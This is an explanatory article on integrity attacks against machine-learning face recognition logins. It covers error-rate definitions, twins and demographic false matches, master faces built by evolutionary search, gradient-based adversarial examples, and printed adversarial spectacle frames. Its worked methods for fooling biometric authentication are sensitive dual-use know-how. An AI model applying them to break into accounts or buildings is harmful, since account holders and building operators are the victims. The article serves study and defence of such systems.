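# Integrity attacks on machine learning: how attackers choose a model's output, with face recognition for authentication as the main example

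## What is an integrity attack, and how can it fool a face login?

A face login admits people by comparing the face in front of a camera with a face that an enrolled user recorded earlier. Phones and some office doors work this way, and online identity checks similarly compare a person's face with the photograph on an identity document. Such a system sometimes accepts a stranger as the enrolled user. This can happen by chance, because some people look alike and no comparison is perfect. But if the stranger deliberately caused the error, with a mask, a photograph of the user, a doctored video stream or a change to the software, it is an integrity attack, which is an attack that makes a system produce outputs or behaviour the attacker chooses.

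*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the attack catalogue of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reports that ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its identity checks in the second half of 2020. Several US state workforce agencies relied on those checks, and the people trying to fool them wanted to collect unemployment benefits. Some wore masks, while others used deepfakes (synthetic images or video of a person) or pictures and videos of somebody else. The figure counts only the attempts that ID.me noticed, so it doesn't show how often such attempts succeed.

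A face login uses a machine learning model to recognise people. Developers train the model on a large collection of labelled photographs, from which it learns patterns that distinguish one person from another, instead of writing rules for each face. One network attacked in *Accessorize to a Crime* (Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2016) was trained on about 2.6 million pictures of 2,622 celebrities and was 98.95% accurate on a standard face recognition test.

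A figure like that is an average over ordinary photographs, and a good average offers little protection against an attacker. *SoK*, a survey of attacks on machine learning (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016), explains that training minimises the expected error over the inputs developers expect to see, so a model can do very well overall and still be badly wrong on inputs that almost never occur. An attacker can choose exactly those inputs.

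### Integrity, availability and confidentiality

The definition above comes from the same survey, in which Papernot and colleagues describe integrity attacks as those that "induce particular outputs or behaviors of the adversary's choosing". Their example is an attacker who undermines the integrity of an authentication process by inducing false positives in a face recognition system. The NIST definition, from Vassilev and colleagues, is a little narrower. It describes an integrity violation as deliberate interference that forces a system "to misperform against its intended objectives" and produce predictions that suit the attacker. They also apply the term to generative AI, where an attacker can violate integrity through prompt injection (slipping instructions into text that a language model reads).

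The two definitions mostly cover the same events, but the word "interference" helps with borderline cases. A man who unlocks his twin brother's phone with his own face gets the output he wanted and has no right to it, but he hasn't interfered with the system, which wrongly accepted an ordinary input. The usual term for him is a zero-effort impostor, someone who presents their own face under another person's identity without trying to deceive the system. Sharif and colleagues point out that developers have traditionally tested face recognition against only this kind of impostor. Such tests produce the false match rate, the share of comparisons between different people that a system wrongly declares matches.

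Computer security has long classified attacks by what they damage, and integrity is only one of the categories. An attack on availability prevents other people from using the system promptly and reliably. An attacker might flood the login server with requests, or corrupt the model until it rejects everyone, including the rightful user. An attack on confidentiality extracts information that should have stayed secret, such as the model's parameters or its training photographs. NIST classifies confidentiality attacks under "privacy".

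These categories overlap in practice. Papernot and colleagues observe that integrity and availability attacks both work on the model's outputs and often use similar methods. A breach of confidentiality can also help an attacker gain a false acceptance. Researchers have reconstructed face images of enrolled users from a recognition network, and an attacker could hold such an image up to the camera. Sharif and colleagues expect checks against fake faces to catch this, but a stolen copy of the model would help in a subtler way, by letting the attacker test attempts in private.

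### False positive or false negative?

Whether an integrity attack causes a false positive or a false negative depends on which class is called positive. Papernot's group wrote of false positives in the case of a face login, while an early taxonomy of attacks on learning systems, *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006), ties integrity attacks to false negatives. Its running example is an intrusion detection system, software that watches network traffic and raises an alarm when something looks hostile. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) explicitly defines the malicious class as positive. An alarm is therefore a positive, and an attack that raises no alarm is a false negative.

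Face recognition uses the opposite convention. According to ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Vocabulary — Part 37* (2022), the international standard for biometric terms, a match is a positive comparison decision, so a stranger whom the login accepts is a false positive. Under either convention, the system has accepted something hostile as legitimate.

Barreno's group also described the integrity goal as keeping attackers away from system assets, which avoids having to settle what "positive" means. In *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (2017, first published in a journal in 2014), Biggio, Fumera and Roli applied the group's taxonomy to a login with a face reader and a fingerprint reader. They class an impostor's attempt to pass as a genuine user as a targeted integrity violation.

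Watchlists can cause the same confusion. Suppose a stadium compares every visitor's face with a list of banned people. A match is still a positive, but now it raises an alarm, so a banned visitor wants a false negative, in which the system fails to match him to the list.

| Setting | What "positive" means | Error that lets the attacker through |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusion detector or spam filter | The input is hostile | False negative |
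| Face login | The two faces belong to the same person | False positive |
| Face watchlist | The visitor is on the list | False negative |

Sharif and colleagues call an attack impersonation when the attacker wants the system to recognise her as a specific other person, and dodging when she wants it to recognise her as anyone but herself. ISO/IEC calls these attackers impostors and concealers, respectively. The standard's term "false acceptance" applies at a stadium as well as at a login, because it refers to the person's claim and not to the result of the comparison. The visitor at the stadium is in effect claiming that he is *not* on the list. If he is on it and the system lets him pass, it has falsely accepted his claim, even though the comparison found no match.

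For Barreno's group, an integrity attack gets something hostile past a filter. Papernot's definition covers any output the attacker has chosen, including cases that the older definition fits badly. For example, Sharif and colleagues imagine an attacker who tricks surveillance systems in several distant places into "detecting" her at the same time, to confuse the police. Nothing hostile gets past a filter, and the system as a whole keeps working, but it produces the output she wanted. The wider definition seems better for face recognition, where a false match caused by an attacker can itself do harm.

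### From the camera to the decision

Papernot and colleagues describe the inference pipeline of any deployed machine learning system as four stages: the system collects inputs from sensors or stored data, processes them digitally, runs the model on them, and passes the output to something or someone that acts on it. A face login has a few more steps, one of which happens long before anyone tries to log in.

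That early step is enrolment. The user shows their face to a camera, perhaps in a bank branch or alone at home with a new phone, and the system stores a reference under the user's name. Every later login attempt depends on this reference, so if it was made from the wrong face, the system can admit the wrong person every time, even if every other part works perfectly.

A login attempt begins when a person claims an identity, either by typing a user name or by picking up a phone that has one owner. The camera then turns the scene into pixels, which depend on lighting, pose and distance. An attacker who cannot get at the device cannot set the pixel values directly and can only change what is in front of the camera. This makes the attack harder than writing a spam e-mail that fools a filter.

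Next, a detector finds the face in the picture, and software aligns it so that the eyes and mouth are in roughly the same place in every photograph. Sharif's team used a two-dimensional affine transformation, which can shift, rotate, stretch and shear an image. Liveness detection, which checks that the face belongs to a live person who is present, often runs around this point.

The model then turns the aligned face into a template, a vector of numbers also known as an embedding. Training has arranged matters so that two photographs of one person give vectors that point in similar directions, and photographs of different people give vectors that point in different ones. The individual numbers seldom have a meaning that a person could name. (Strictly speaking, ISO/IEC reserves "template" for the stored vector and treats the fresh one as part of the "probe". Everyday usage has one word for both.)

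Comparison is the simplest step in the chain. Let x be the fresh template and y the stored one. A common measure of their closeness is the cosine of the angle between them, which is their inner product divided by the product of their lengths. If the system first scales both vectors to length one, the division drops out and the similarity score is

s = ⟨x, y⟩ = x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ + … + xₙyₙ.

The score s lies between −1 and 1. The system accepts the login if s ≥ t, where t is a threshold.

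Real templates contain a few hundred numbers, but this example uses three. Let the enrolled reference be y = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and the threshold t = 0.7. When the user returns on another day, in different light, the model computes x = (0.8, 0.6, 0). The score is 0.48 + 0.48 + 0 = 0.96, so the system accepts the user. A stranger whose face gives (0, 0.6, 0.8) scores 0.48, so the system rejects her. If she alters what the camera sees so that her template changes to (0.48, 0.64, 0.6), her score becomes 0.288 + 0.512 + 0 = 0.80, and the system accepts her.

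With t = 0.7, the login accepts any vector within about 46 degrees of the user's reference y, and her new template is about 37 degrees away. The accepted vectors form a cone around y, and she only had to get her template inside it. She didn't have to reproduce the user's face or even look like the user to a human observer. Raising t would narrow the cone and make the attack harder, but the login would also reject the real user more often, for example when the camera angle is bad or they have a new haircut.

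Some systems report a distance instead of a similarity, so a low number means a match. For vectors of length one, the choice doesn't affect security. The squared distance equals 2 − 2s, where s is the similarity, so any threshold on distance has an equivalent threshold on similarity.

The last step is the decision that somebody acts on. ISO/IEC calls this the application decision and separates it from the comparison decision (match or non-match), because it may draw on other information. A bank might require a known device in addition to a match, and a border officer might overrule the machine. How much a false match helps an attacker depends heavily on what other checks are in place.

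All of this describes face verification, which compares the presented face with the reference of one claimed person. A one-to-many search compares the face with many references and returns the best candidates, or reports that someone on file is similar enough. Police searches work this way, as do doors that open for any employee without a badge or PIN. Such doors are easier for an impostor to fool than face verification, because she can succeed by resembling anyone on file.

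### What the attacker wants, knows and touches

Nobody can say whether a face login is secure without first specifying the attacker. Biggio and colleagues propose describing the attacker by goal, knowledge and capability, and their test case shows that an attacker can succeed with little knowledge and capability. Their simulated impostor knew whose account he wanted and which body traits the system read, but not its decision rule or threshold. He got no feedback, and he could fake either the face or the fingerprint but not both. The system wrongly accepted one impostor in a thousand when nothing was faked, and one in ten when the impostor used a perfect replica of the user's face with his own fingerprint. The simulation gave the fake exactly the same score as the real face, which the researchers concede may be too pessimistic.

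Vassilev and colleagues call an attack untargeted if the attacker wants any wrong output, and targeted if the attacker wants a particular one. (Barreno's group used "targeted" for an attack that concentrates on a particular input, such as one specific spam message.) Dodging is untargeted and impersonation is targeted, so one would expect dodging to be easier, since many outputs will do. Sharif and colleagues found partial support for this when they printed patterned spectacle frames and wore them in front of a camera. All three wearers dodged recognition at least 80% of the time. Success at impersonation varied much more. One man passed as the actress Milla Jovovich in 87.87% of attempts, while another passed as the actor Clive Owen in only 16.13%.

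Those figures do not carry over directly to a login, because the networks in these experiments assigned each face to the most probable person in a fixed set of known people. A verification system compares two templates and answers only yes or no. When a stranger claims to be Alice, the only wrong answer is yes, which is also the answer the stranger wants, so causing any error is the same as causing a chosen one. The distinction still applies to the choice of victim, since an attacker who wants Alice's bank account must match Alice, while one who wants to get into a building may only need to match someone who works there.

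A white-box attacker knows the model's internals and a black-box attacker does not, but the exact definitions vary. Vassilev and colleagues require full knowledge for a white-box attack, including the training data, and call the intermediate cases gray-box. Papernot and colleagues call an attack white-box when the attacker has some information about the model or its training data. NIST justifies assuming full knowledge chiefly as a way to test a system against the worst case. The assumption can also be realistic, because companies compress models and ship them inside phones, where a skilled person may be able to recover them.

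A black-box attacker can't see inside the model, so she has to learn from the login's responses. How much she learns depends on what the login shows her, and a similarity score tells her much more than a yes or no. Barreno and colleagues noted in 2006 that even a refusal such as "Request denied" lets an attacker probe for what the system will accept.

What she can touch is easiest to see by writing the acceptance rule out in full. Let c be the camera's picture, a the detection and alignment, f the model, and y the stored reference. The system accepts if

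⟨f(a(c)), y⟩ ≥ t.

To turn a rejection into an acceptance, an attacker has to change something in this line or override its result.

| What the attacker touches | Part of the rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The face before the camera | c | A mask, a photograph or printed spectacle frames (presentation attack) |
| The data after the camera | c or a(c) | A prepared video in place of the live one (injection attack) |
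| The training data or the model | f | A hidden rule that responds to a trigger (backdoor) |
| The enrolled reference | y | The attacker's face on file under the user's name |
| The threshold or the decision | t, or the result | Software that reports a match whatever the score |

Most research on integrity attacks concerns changes to the model's input. *FACESEC*, a framework for testing the robustness of face recognition, separates changes to individual pixels from accessories that a person can wear. To change pixels, an attacker needs access to the image data after the camera has captured it. An accessory's effect has to survive capture and alignment, so physical attacks often need larger changes, as Papernot and colleagues note. FACESEC also distinguishes attacks made for one input from universal attacks, which use a single pattern that works on many inputs.

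Attacks on the input also differ in whether the model makes a mistake. The spectacle frames cause it to misidentify the face, but when it is shown a good video of the real user, it correctly gives a high score because both pictures show the same person. The login is fooled because it wrongly assumes that this person is standing in front of the camera. A more accurate model would not prevent this, so the defense depends on liveness detection and on protecting the path from the camera to the model.

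Attacks on training happen earlier. Barreno's group called them causative, and called attacks that leave the training alone exploratory. An attacker who can add or alter training photographs, or modify the model's parameters, changes f for everyone who uses the system. A backdoor is unusual because it generally requires access twice. The attacker plants the rule during training, and somebody must then show the trigger to the camera at login.

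The stored reference fits awkwardly into these schemes. Vassilev and colleagues list six attacker capabilities: control of the training data, the model, the test inputs and the source code, the ability to send queries, and a "label limit". The last is really a restriction, meaning that the attacker cannot choose the labels on training examples. An enrolled face fits none of the six. It is not training data, because the model usually learns nothing from it, and it is not the input under test. Yet an attacker who controls the stored reference does not need to deceive the model. The biometric standard does cover this problem, with an entry for enrolment records that someone has created or modified for wrongful purposes.

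At the end of the chain, an intruder with an administrator's password could lower the threshold t or make the software report a match every time. Papernot and colleagues include tampering with outputs in the attack surface of a machine learning system. NIST leaves attacks on the underlying platform to conventional cybersecurity, which is reasonable because the remedies are passwords, access rights and signed software, but the person who runs the door has to worry about attacks on both the model and the platform.

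## What does a false match rate say about a deliberate attacker?

Whoever installs a face login usually chooses its threshold to get an acceptable false match rate (FMR), which is the share of pairs of different people that score above the threshold. To set it, a tester takes photographs of many different people and computes the similarity score for every pair. If 100 out of a million pairs score above the threshold, the FMR is 1 in 10,000. To get an FMR of 1 in a million, the tester raises the threshold until only one pair scores above it.

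Raising it has a cost. The false non-match rate (FNMR) is the share of comparisons between two pictures of the same person that the system wrongly declares non-matches. With S for the similarity score and t for the threshold, the two rates are

FMR(t) = P(S ≥ t | different people)

FNMR(t) = P(S < t | same person).

As t goes up, the FMR can only fall or stay the same, and the FNMR can only rise or stay the same. Moving the threshold therefore trades intruders against locked-out users, and only a better model or better photographs can reduce both. (Many papers write "false acceptance rate" for the FMR. Strictly, that term covers the whole system, including errors outside the comparison.)

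Real thresholds are lower than the 0.7 used in the earlier example. *On the (Limited) Generalization of MasterFace Attacks* (Terhörst, Bierbaum and colleagues, 2022) gives typical distance thresholds for recent models of 1.18 for an FMR of 1 in 1,000 and 1.12 for 1 in 10,000. As cosine scores, these are about 0.30 and 0.37. A login at the stricter setting accepts every template within about 68 degrees of the user's.

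In three dimensions, a cone that wide would contain almost a third of all directions, but in 512 dimensions, a common length for a template, nearly all directions are close to perpendicular to any given one. If the templates of faces were spread evenly over all directions, two strangers would reach a score of 0.37 less than once in a trillion comparisons. They actually reach it once in 10,000, so the templates of real faces must be heavily clustered, which an attacker can exploit.

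### Accuracy in NIST's tests

NIST continually tests face recognition algorithms from companies and universities, and they have become much more accurate. In slides for a conference in April 2025, NIST scientist Patrick Grother compared algorithms with the FMR fixed at one in a million. The FNMR ranged from 28% for old algorithms to less than 0.2% for the best new ones (Grother, 2025, *NIST's Face Recognition + Analysis Evaluations*).

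Algorithms ranked well below the top can now run at this setting too. The March 2026 edition of the test covered more than 350 algorithms, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*. Iris ID's algorithm came 112th on pairs of border photographs. At an FMR of one in a million, its FNMR was 1.08%, which means it would wrongly reject a genuine traveller about once in 93 comparisons.

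These figures all describe zero-effort impostors. NIST tests the detection of fake faces and of morphs (blends of two people's faces) separately. The FMR is the probability that a randomly chosen stranger's face falls inside the cone of accepted templates around a randomly chosen user. A deliberate attacker can instead search for an input whose template falls inside the cone. He needs only one, and at least one always exists because the system has to accept the user's own face. A lower FMR makes a random match less likely, but it doesn't cap the success rate of an attacker who searches. *Breaking High Confidence* (Kim, Paik and colleagues, 2026) reports successful attacks even at thresholds set for an FMR of one in a million.

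### Repeated attempts and large databases

The FMR is a rate per comparison, and an impostor may get more than one attempt. At an FMR of 1 in 10,000, the chance that at least one of five independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.9999⁵, or about 0.05%. In *Casting the Net! Revisiting MasterFace Impersonation Attacks*, Paik and Hwang (2026) checked this by trying five random faces on each of several thousand people. At least one of the five matched for 0.054% of the people with ElasticFace, an openly available model, and for 0.049% with Amazon's commercial face comparison service.

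The chance that at least one attempt succeeds cannot exceed the sum of the separate chances, so the FMR multiplied by the number of attempts is an upper limit, whether or not the attempts are independent. An ordinary impostor's chance is usually well below this limit because he has only one face. His second attempt produces nearly the same template as his first, so a system that has rejected him once will probably reject him again, although a change of light or angle may be enough if his score was just below the threshold. To exceed the limit, an attacker needs faces that each have a better than 1 in 10,000 chance of matching on a single attempt.

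Databases make a much bigger difference. Suppose a door opens for anyone on file, 10,000 people are on file, and a stranger walks up. If the comparisons are independent, the probability that he matches at least one of them is

1 − 0.9999^10,000 ≈ 63%.

By the same formula, a door that should open for no more than 1% of strangers could have only about 100 people on file at this FMR. With 10,000 on file, it would need an FMR of about one in a million.

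These comparisons are not independent either, because they all involve the same stranger, and some faces match other people far more readily than most. If one face in ten matched 1 in 1,000 people and the other nine matched nobody, the average would still be 1 in 10,000. But a random stranger would open the door about 10% of the time, because one stranger in ten would almost always get in and the rest never would. Biometrics researchers call people who easily pass as others "wolves" and people whom others easily impersonate "lambs". An attacker who could tell in advance which people are wolves would get in far more often than one would expect from the average.

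The formula also assumes that a search consists of separate one-to-one comparisons, but NIST points out that some search algorithms work differently. The error rates of those algorithms have to be measured in their own tests.

Even when the error rate per comparison is small, many users can experience a false match over time. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Vulnerabilities of Face Recognition Systems*, asked 73 users whether a face recognition system had ever mistaken them for someone else, and 35 said yes. This is weak evidence because it relies on the memories of a few volunteers. The survey also counted people instead of attempts, so it can't be used to calculate an error rate.

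### Twins, relatives and demographic groups

Some wolves are easy to find because they are related to the victim. In *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)*, Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues (2022) tested NIST's collection of algorithms on 5,938 images from 698 pairs of twins. They set each algorithm's threshold to give an FMR of 1 in 10,000 between people of the same sex in a general population of police mugshots. The table gives the results for five of the more accurate algorithms.

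| People compared | Share of comparisons wrongly declared matches |
|---|---|
| Unrelated people of the same sex | 0.01% |
| Fraternal twins of different sex | 3–16% |
| Fraternal twins of the same sex | 78–85% |
| Identical twins | more than 99% |

The figures for fraternal twins are rough because about 90% of the images with a known twin type were of identical twins. But the gap between 0.01% and 78% is too large to be explained by sampling error.

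Raising the threshold doesn't solve the problem, because identical twins score about as high as two photographs of one person. A threshold strict enough to reject the twin would also reject the user. Improvements in general accuracy haven't helped so far either. Hanaoka and colleagues suggest using fine skin texture, which differs even between identical twins, but many recognition networks shrink the image before analysing it and lose that detail.

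Twins and other multiple births made up about 3% of US births in 2020, so most people don't need to worry about a twin. Other siblings are a more common risk, but the NIST study excluded images labelled as siblings, parents or children. Fraternal twins are genetically no closer than other full siblings, so same-sex siblings probably also match much more often than strangers do, though a difference in age should lower the rate.

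Twins may also explain some of the remaining error in large searches. In his slides, Grother describes an accuracy curve that "hits a wall", where pairs of supposedly different people score as high as genuine matches, and asks whether they are twins. ROC, a company that submits algorithms to NIST, also listed twins as a possible cause in a talk at the conference, along with poor images, mislabelled photographs and unrelated look-alikes.

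Among unrelated people, the FMR varies by demographic group. NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, last updated in March 2025, set each algorithm's overall FMR to 0.00003 and then measured it separately by region of birth, age group and sex, comparing people only with others of the same group. The rates differed even when the photographs were excellent, because some algorithms give strangers in one group systematically higher scores than strangers in another. Too few training photographs of a group can cause this.

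A search magnifies the difference. For example, if one group's rate were ten times the overall rate, or 0.0003, a stranger from that group would match someone in a database of 1,000 people from the same group about 26% of the time, compared with 3% at the overall rate.

An attacker can exploit all of this without any technical skill. An attacker who sends someone to pose as an account holder would pick an impostor of the same sex, age and ancestry, ideally a close relative of the account holder. Random pairs include many that no attacker would choose, such as a young woman and an old man, so an FMR measured on them understates this impostor's chance of being accepted.

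### Master faces

A relative is useful against one victim, but a master face is a single image that matches many people. An attacker could try it on an account without knowing what the owner looks like. *Generating Master Faces for Dictionary Attacks with a Network-Assisted Latent Space Evolution* (Shmelkin, Friedlander and Wolf, 2021) searched for such faces with an image generator, a network that turns a list of 512 numbers into a realistic portrait.

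Their search worked by trial and error. An evolutionary algorithm generated a batch of lists, the generator turned each list into a face, and a recognition model compared every face with photographs of thousands of people. The algorithm then generated a new batch close to the lists whose faces had matched the most people, and the process repeated. The search could not follow a gradient because the number of matches changes in whole steps. To cover more of the population, the researchers removed everyone the first master face had matched and searched for a face that matched as many of the remaining people as possible. They continued this way until they had nine master faces.

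They had first tried a shortcut, and its failure shows why the search was needed. For Dlib, one of their three recognition models, they found nine points in template space that together matched about 92% of the people in the dataset. But when they turned those points back into pictures, the best picture matched only about 2%. It is fairly easy to find points that cover the template space, but hard to find a real image whose template is close to one of them.

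The dataset was Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), with one photograph each of 5,749 people. Nine master faces together matched 63.92% of these people with Dlib, 43.82% with FaceNet and 44.15% with SphereFace. FaceNet and SphereFace ran at a false match rate of about 1 in 1,000. At that rate, nine random faces would together match at most about 0.9% of the people. Dlib ran at its recommended threshold.

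Those percentages overstate the danger to a new victim, because they come from the same people the search used. In a fairer test, Shmelkin and colleagues kept 1,711 people out of the search and tried a single master face on them. It still matched 21.56% of them with Dlib, 16.60% with FaceNet and 17.60% with SphereFace.

But all three models were already old, and an attacker would rarely have the exact model that protects an account. Terhörst and colleagues tested the published master faces, and some from another research team, on six newer models and three datasets. At an FMR of 1 in 1,000, a master face matched on average between 0.01% and 0.31% of the people in a dataset, much like an ordinary stranger's face. They concluded that each master face relies on crowded regions specific to the model it was made for.

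They also argued that better models would leave attackers less to exploit. If a model separated all identities perfectly, the number of people who fit into the template space would grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, while the number a single face could match would grow only polynomially. The share covered by even the best master face would therefore shrink towards zero. The calculation extrapolates from 10 dimensions to 512, so it gives only a rough estimate of the effect. More importantly, it assumes there is none of the clustering that makes master faces possible, and the results for twins alone show that current models don't separate everyone.

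Even if master faces made for an old model fail on a newer one, the newer model can have master faces of its own. *Generating 2D and 3D Master Faces for Dictionary Attacks* (Friedlander, Shmelkin and Wolf, 2022) ran the search directly on newer models and again found master faces, though much weaker ones. Nine faces matched 8.63% of LFW with MagFace and 6–7% with two versions of ElasticFace, at an FMR of about 1 in 1,000. On a more ethnically diverse dataset, with a looser threshold, nine faces made for ElasticFace matched 13–15% of the people used in the search but only 6–7% of new people. Nine random faces would have matched up to about 2.7%, so the master faces were roughly twice as effective as random ones against new people.

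Paik and Hwang revived the idea in 2026 by dropping the assumption that the attacker has no access to the model. Many companies build their face logins on a commercial comparison service, and often say which one. Anyone can buy access to the same service and see its scores for any pair of faces they choose. Paik and Hwang used such scores to work out how the service arranges faces relative to one another, found the most crowded regions, and generated a face for each. Many of these faces looked like white men but also matched women and people of other ancestries.

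At FMRs of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000, with 5 to 30 attempts, their faces succeeded 1.75 to 9.5 times as often as random ones. The ratios at the strictest settings are based on very few matches. In one case, five faces matched about four people out of 10,572, compared with about one for random faces. The advantage at 1 in 10,000 is better supported. With Amazon's service, five attempts succeeded against 0.143% of the people in LFW, compared with 0.049% for random faces. With thirty attempts, the rates were 0.817% and 0.294%.

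The same experiments qualify the finding that master faces don't carry over between models. Five faces made on the researchers' own model and tested on ElasticFace matched 0.171% of people in another dataset, about three times the rate for random faces. Against Amazon's service, such faces did better than random ones on that dataset but slightly worse on LFW.

Paik and Hwang gave their image files directly to the comparison software rather than attacking a working login, so a camera or a liveness check might have stopped the attack. For a login that protects one account, even a successful master face adds only a fraction of a percentage point to the attacker's chances in five attempts. But at a door with 1,000 people on file, Paik and Hwang's success rate of 0.143% per person would give an attacker about a 76% chance of matching someone, compared with 39% for five random faces.

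## How is an input made that the model takes for a chosen person?

A master face suits an attacker who will accept any victim. An attacker who wants one particular account, and has a copy of the model that protects it, can calculate how each pixel of her own picture affects the score and then change every pixel in the direction that helps. Researchers call the result an adversarial example, an input altered to make a model get it wrong. Sharif and colleagues recount that it was a surprise when Christian Szegedy and others found such inputs for image recognition networks, because the same networks coped very well with new photographs. The altered pictures looked the same as the originals to a human.

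### Raising the score

Let v be the aligned picture of the attacker's face, written as a list of n pixel values between 0 and 1, and let y be the victim's template. The login computes the score s(v) = ⟨f(v), y⟩. To impersonate the victim, the attacker looks for a change d that solves

maximise s(v + d), with |dᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i.

The attacker doesn't need the victim's stored template, because she can get one close to it by running a photograph of the victim through her copy of the model. In dodging, the reverse problem, y is the attacker's own template, and she minimises s(v + d) under the same limit.

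The limit ε keeps the altered picture close to the original, and it comes from research on changes that people can't see. Nobody looks at the picture at an unattended login, so an attacker might accept a much larger change as long as the software still finds a face.

For a small change, the score behaves almost like a straight line in each pixel value. Let gᵢ be the slope for value i, meaning how fast the score rises as that value goes up. The list of all the slopes is the gradient, and

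s(v + d) ≈ s(v) + g₁d₁ + g₂d₂ + … + gₙdₙ.

The attacker can choose each dᵢ separately. Where the slope is positive, she raises the pixel value by the full ε, and where it is negative, she lowers it by ε. In symbols,

dᵢ = ε · sign(gᵢ),

which raises the score by about ε(|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |gₙ|). This is the fast gradient sign step. For dodging, she flips every sign.

The slopes are easy to compute. Developers train a network with software that computes how its error changes with each parameter, and the same software can compute how the score changes with each pixel.

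### Why tiny changes add up

An invented example shows the size of the effect. Three common face models that Leonenkova, Shumitskaya and colleagues (2026), in *From Pixels to Reality*, used for their own attack take pictures of 112 by 112 pixels with three colour values each, or 37,632 numbers. Suppose a stranger scores 0.05 against the user, the threshold is 0.35, and the slopes have an average size of 0.001. The attacker changes every value by 0.01, which is about two and a half steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. The score rises by

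37,632 × 0.001 × 0.01 ≈ 0.376,

so it goes from 0.05 to about 0.43, and the login accepts her. Each pixel value contributed only about 0.00001.

Camera noise also changes thousands of values by small amounts, but it doesn't let strangers in. Some of the changes move the score toward a match and others move it away, so most of the contributions cancel. If all the slopes in the example were the same size and the signs of the changes were random, the score would typically move by the size of √37,632 ≈ 194 contributions, or about 0.002. The attacker's change is no larger at any pixel, but all 37,632 contributions move the score in the same direction.

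According to Sharif and colleagues, researchers first explained adversarial examples as rare blind spots that training had not covered. Later researchers pointed out that the output of each unit in a network depends on a weighted sum of its inputs, so slight changes to many inputs can add up to a large change in the sum.

### Repeating the step

The straight-line approximation holds only near the original picture. As the picture changes, the slopes change too, and one full-sized step may gain much less than the formula promises. The usual remedy is to take many small steps and recalculate the gradient after each one:

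vₖ₊₁ = Π(vₖ + α · sign(∇s(vₖ))).

Here vₖ is the picture after k steps, α is the step size and ∇s(vₖ) is the gradient at that picture. Π is projection, which moves any value outside the limits to the nearest permitted one. If a pixel value began at 0.500 and ε is 0.01, and a step takes it to 0.511, projection moves it back to 0.510.

The method is called projected gradient descent, although an impersonator uses it to increase the model's score for the chosen person. *Accessorize in the Dark* (Cohen and Sharif, 2023) describes many other gradient attacks as slight variants of it. The method is not guaranteed to find the best possible change, but an attacker only needs one that brings the score above the threshold.

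When Sharif's team let a similar method alter any pixel of the face, it succeeded every time. They tested dodging on 20 people and impersonation on 20, using the network trained to recognize 2,622 celebrities. Pixels on the face changed by an average of 1.7 on a scale from 0 to 255.

### From pixels to a face in front of a camera

Those pictures never passed through a camera. When the same team printed a pattern and scanned it, the average error per pixel was 22.9, about 13 times the change that had fooled the network. A pattern that faint would be lost in the printer's errors, even if somebody could paint it on a face.

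Physical attacks therefore change a small area by a large amount. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems*, write the altered picture as

v′ = (1 − M) · v + M · p,

where p is the pattern and M is a mask that equals 1 where a sticker or a pair of glasses covers the face and 0 everywhere else. The attacker no longer limits how far a pixel may change, only where.

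In the invented example, if spectacle frames cover 6.5% of the picture, she can change only about 2,450 values. If the slopes there are of average size, each value must change by about 0.12 to gain the missing 0.30. That is roughly 31 steps out of 255 instead of two and a half, which helps explain why adversarial glasses have such bold patterns.

The pattern also has to keep working when conditions change. The wearer turns her head, the frames slip down her nose, and the light and the distance differ from those in her photographs. A pattern fitted to one picture may fail on the next. So Sharif and colleagues looked for a single change r that worked on a whole set V of pictures of the wearer, by minimising

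Σ L(v + r) + κ₁ · TV(r) + κ₂ · NPS(r), where the sum runs over all v in V.

The loss L is low when the network gives the target a high probability. The networks chose among known people, so the researchers used this probability where a login system would use a similarity score. During the calculation, they shifted and rotated the frames slightly at random to allow for glasses moving on a face.

TV stands for total variation, which measures how sharply neighbouring pixels differ:

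TV(r) = Σ √((rᵢ,ⱼ − rᵢ₊₁,ⱼ)² + (rᵢ,ⱼ − rᵢ,ⱼ₊₁)²).

A low value means a smooth pattern. Cameras don't reliably capture extreme differences between adjacent pixels, and a smooth pattern also looks more like something a person would choose to wear.

For each pixel, the non-printability score (NPS) multiplies the distances between the pixel's colour and each colour in a set that the printer can produce. If the pixel matches any of them, the product is zero, so minimising the score pulls the pattern towards printable colours. The constants κ₁ and κ₂ set how much weight smoothness and printability get relative to fooling the network. Printers also shift the colours they can produce, so the team measured the shift and corrected for it before printing.

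### The spectacle frames of 2016

Three of the researchers wore the frames, which cost about 22 cents a pair to print. They attacked two networks that could recognise them, one trained on ten people and one on 143. Each wearer had one randomly chosen target per network. The right-hand column of the table counts only the photographs in which the target's probability also exceeded a threshold, which the operator of a real system would probably require.

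| Network | Wearer | Target | Recognised as the target | Above the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 people | Man, 41 | Milla Jovovich | 87.87% | 48.48% |
| 10 people | Woman, 24 | One of the other wearers | 88.00% | 75.00% |
| 10 people | Man, 24 | Clive Owen | 16.13% | 0% |
| 143 people | Man, 41 | John Malkovich | 100% | 100% |
| 143 people | Woman, 24 | Colin Powell | 16.22% | 0% |
| 143 people | Man, 24 | Carson Daly | 100% | 100% |

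The results differ so much between pairings that an average would mean little. Sharif and colleagues suspect that some targets are especially hard for some people to impersonate. The youngest man also had trouble with the ten-person network. He was the only person in its training set who wore glasses, and the researchers think the network had learned to associate glasses with him. With normal-sized frames he couldn't dodge recognition in any photograph, and his results against that network come from larger frames that covered 10% of the picture.

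Each percentage describes 30 to 50 photographs of one person wearing one pair of frames, all taken in a single session. The room had no outside windows, and the wearers stood at a fixed distance with a neutral expression and moved their heads only slightly. Photographs this similar tend to succeed or fail together, so the sample is effectively six pairings.

The two perfect scores also came at a lenient threshold. For the 143-person network, the researchers chose a threshold that let through 0.4% of zero-effort impostors, 40 times as many as a false match rate (FMR) of 1 in 10,000 would allow. When they tried to reduce that to zero, the network accepted only 41.42% of genuine attempts. A stronger recognition model would have allowed a stricter test.

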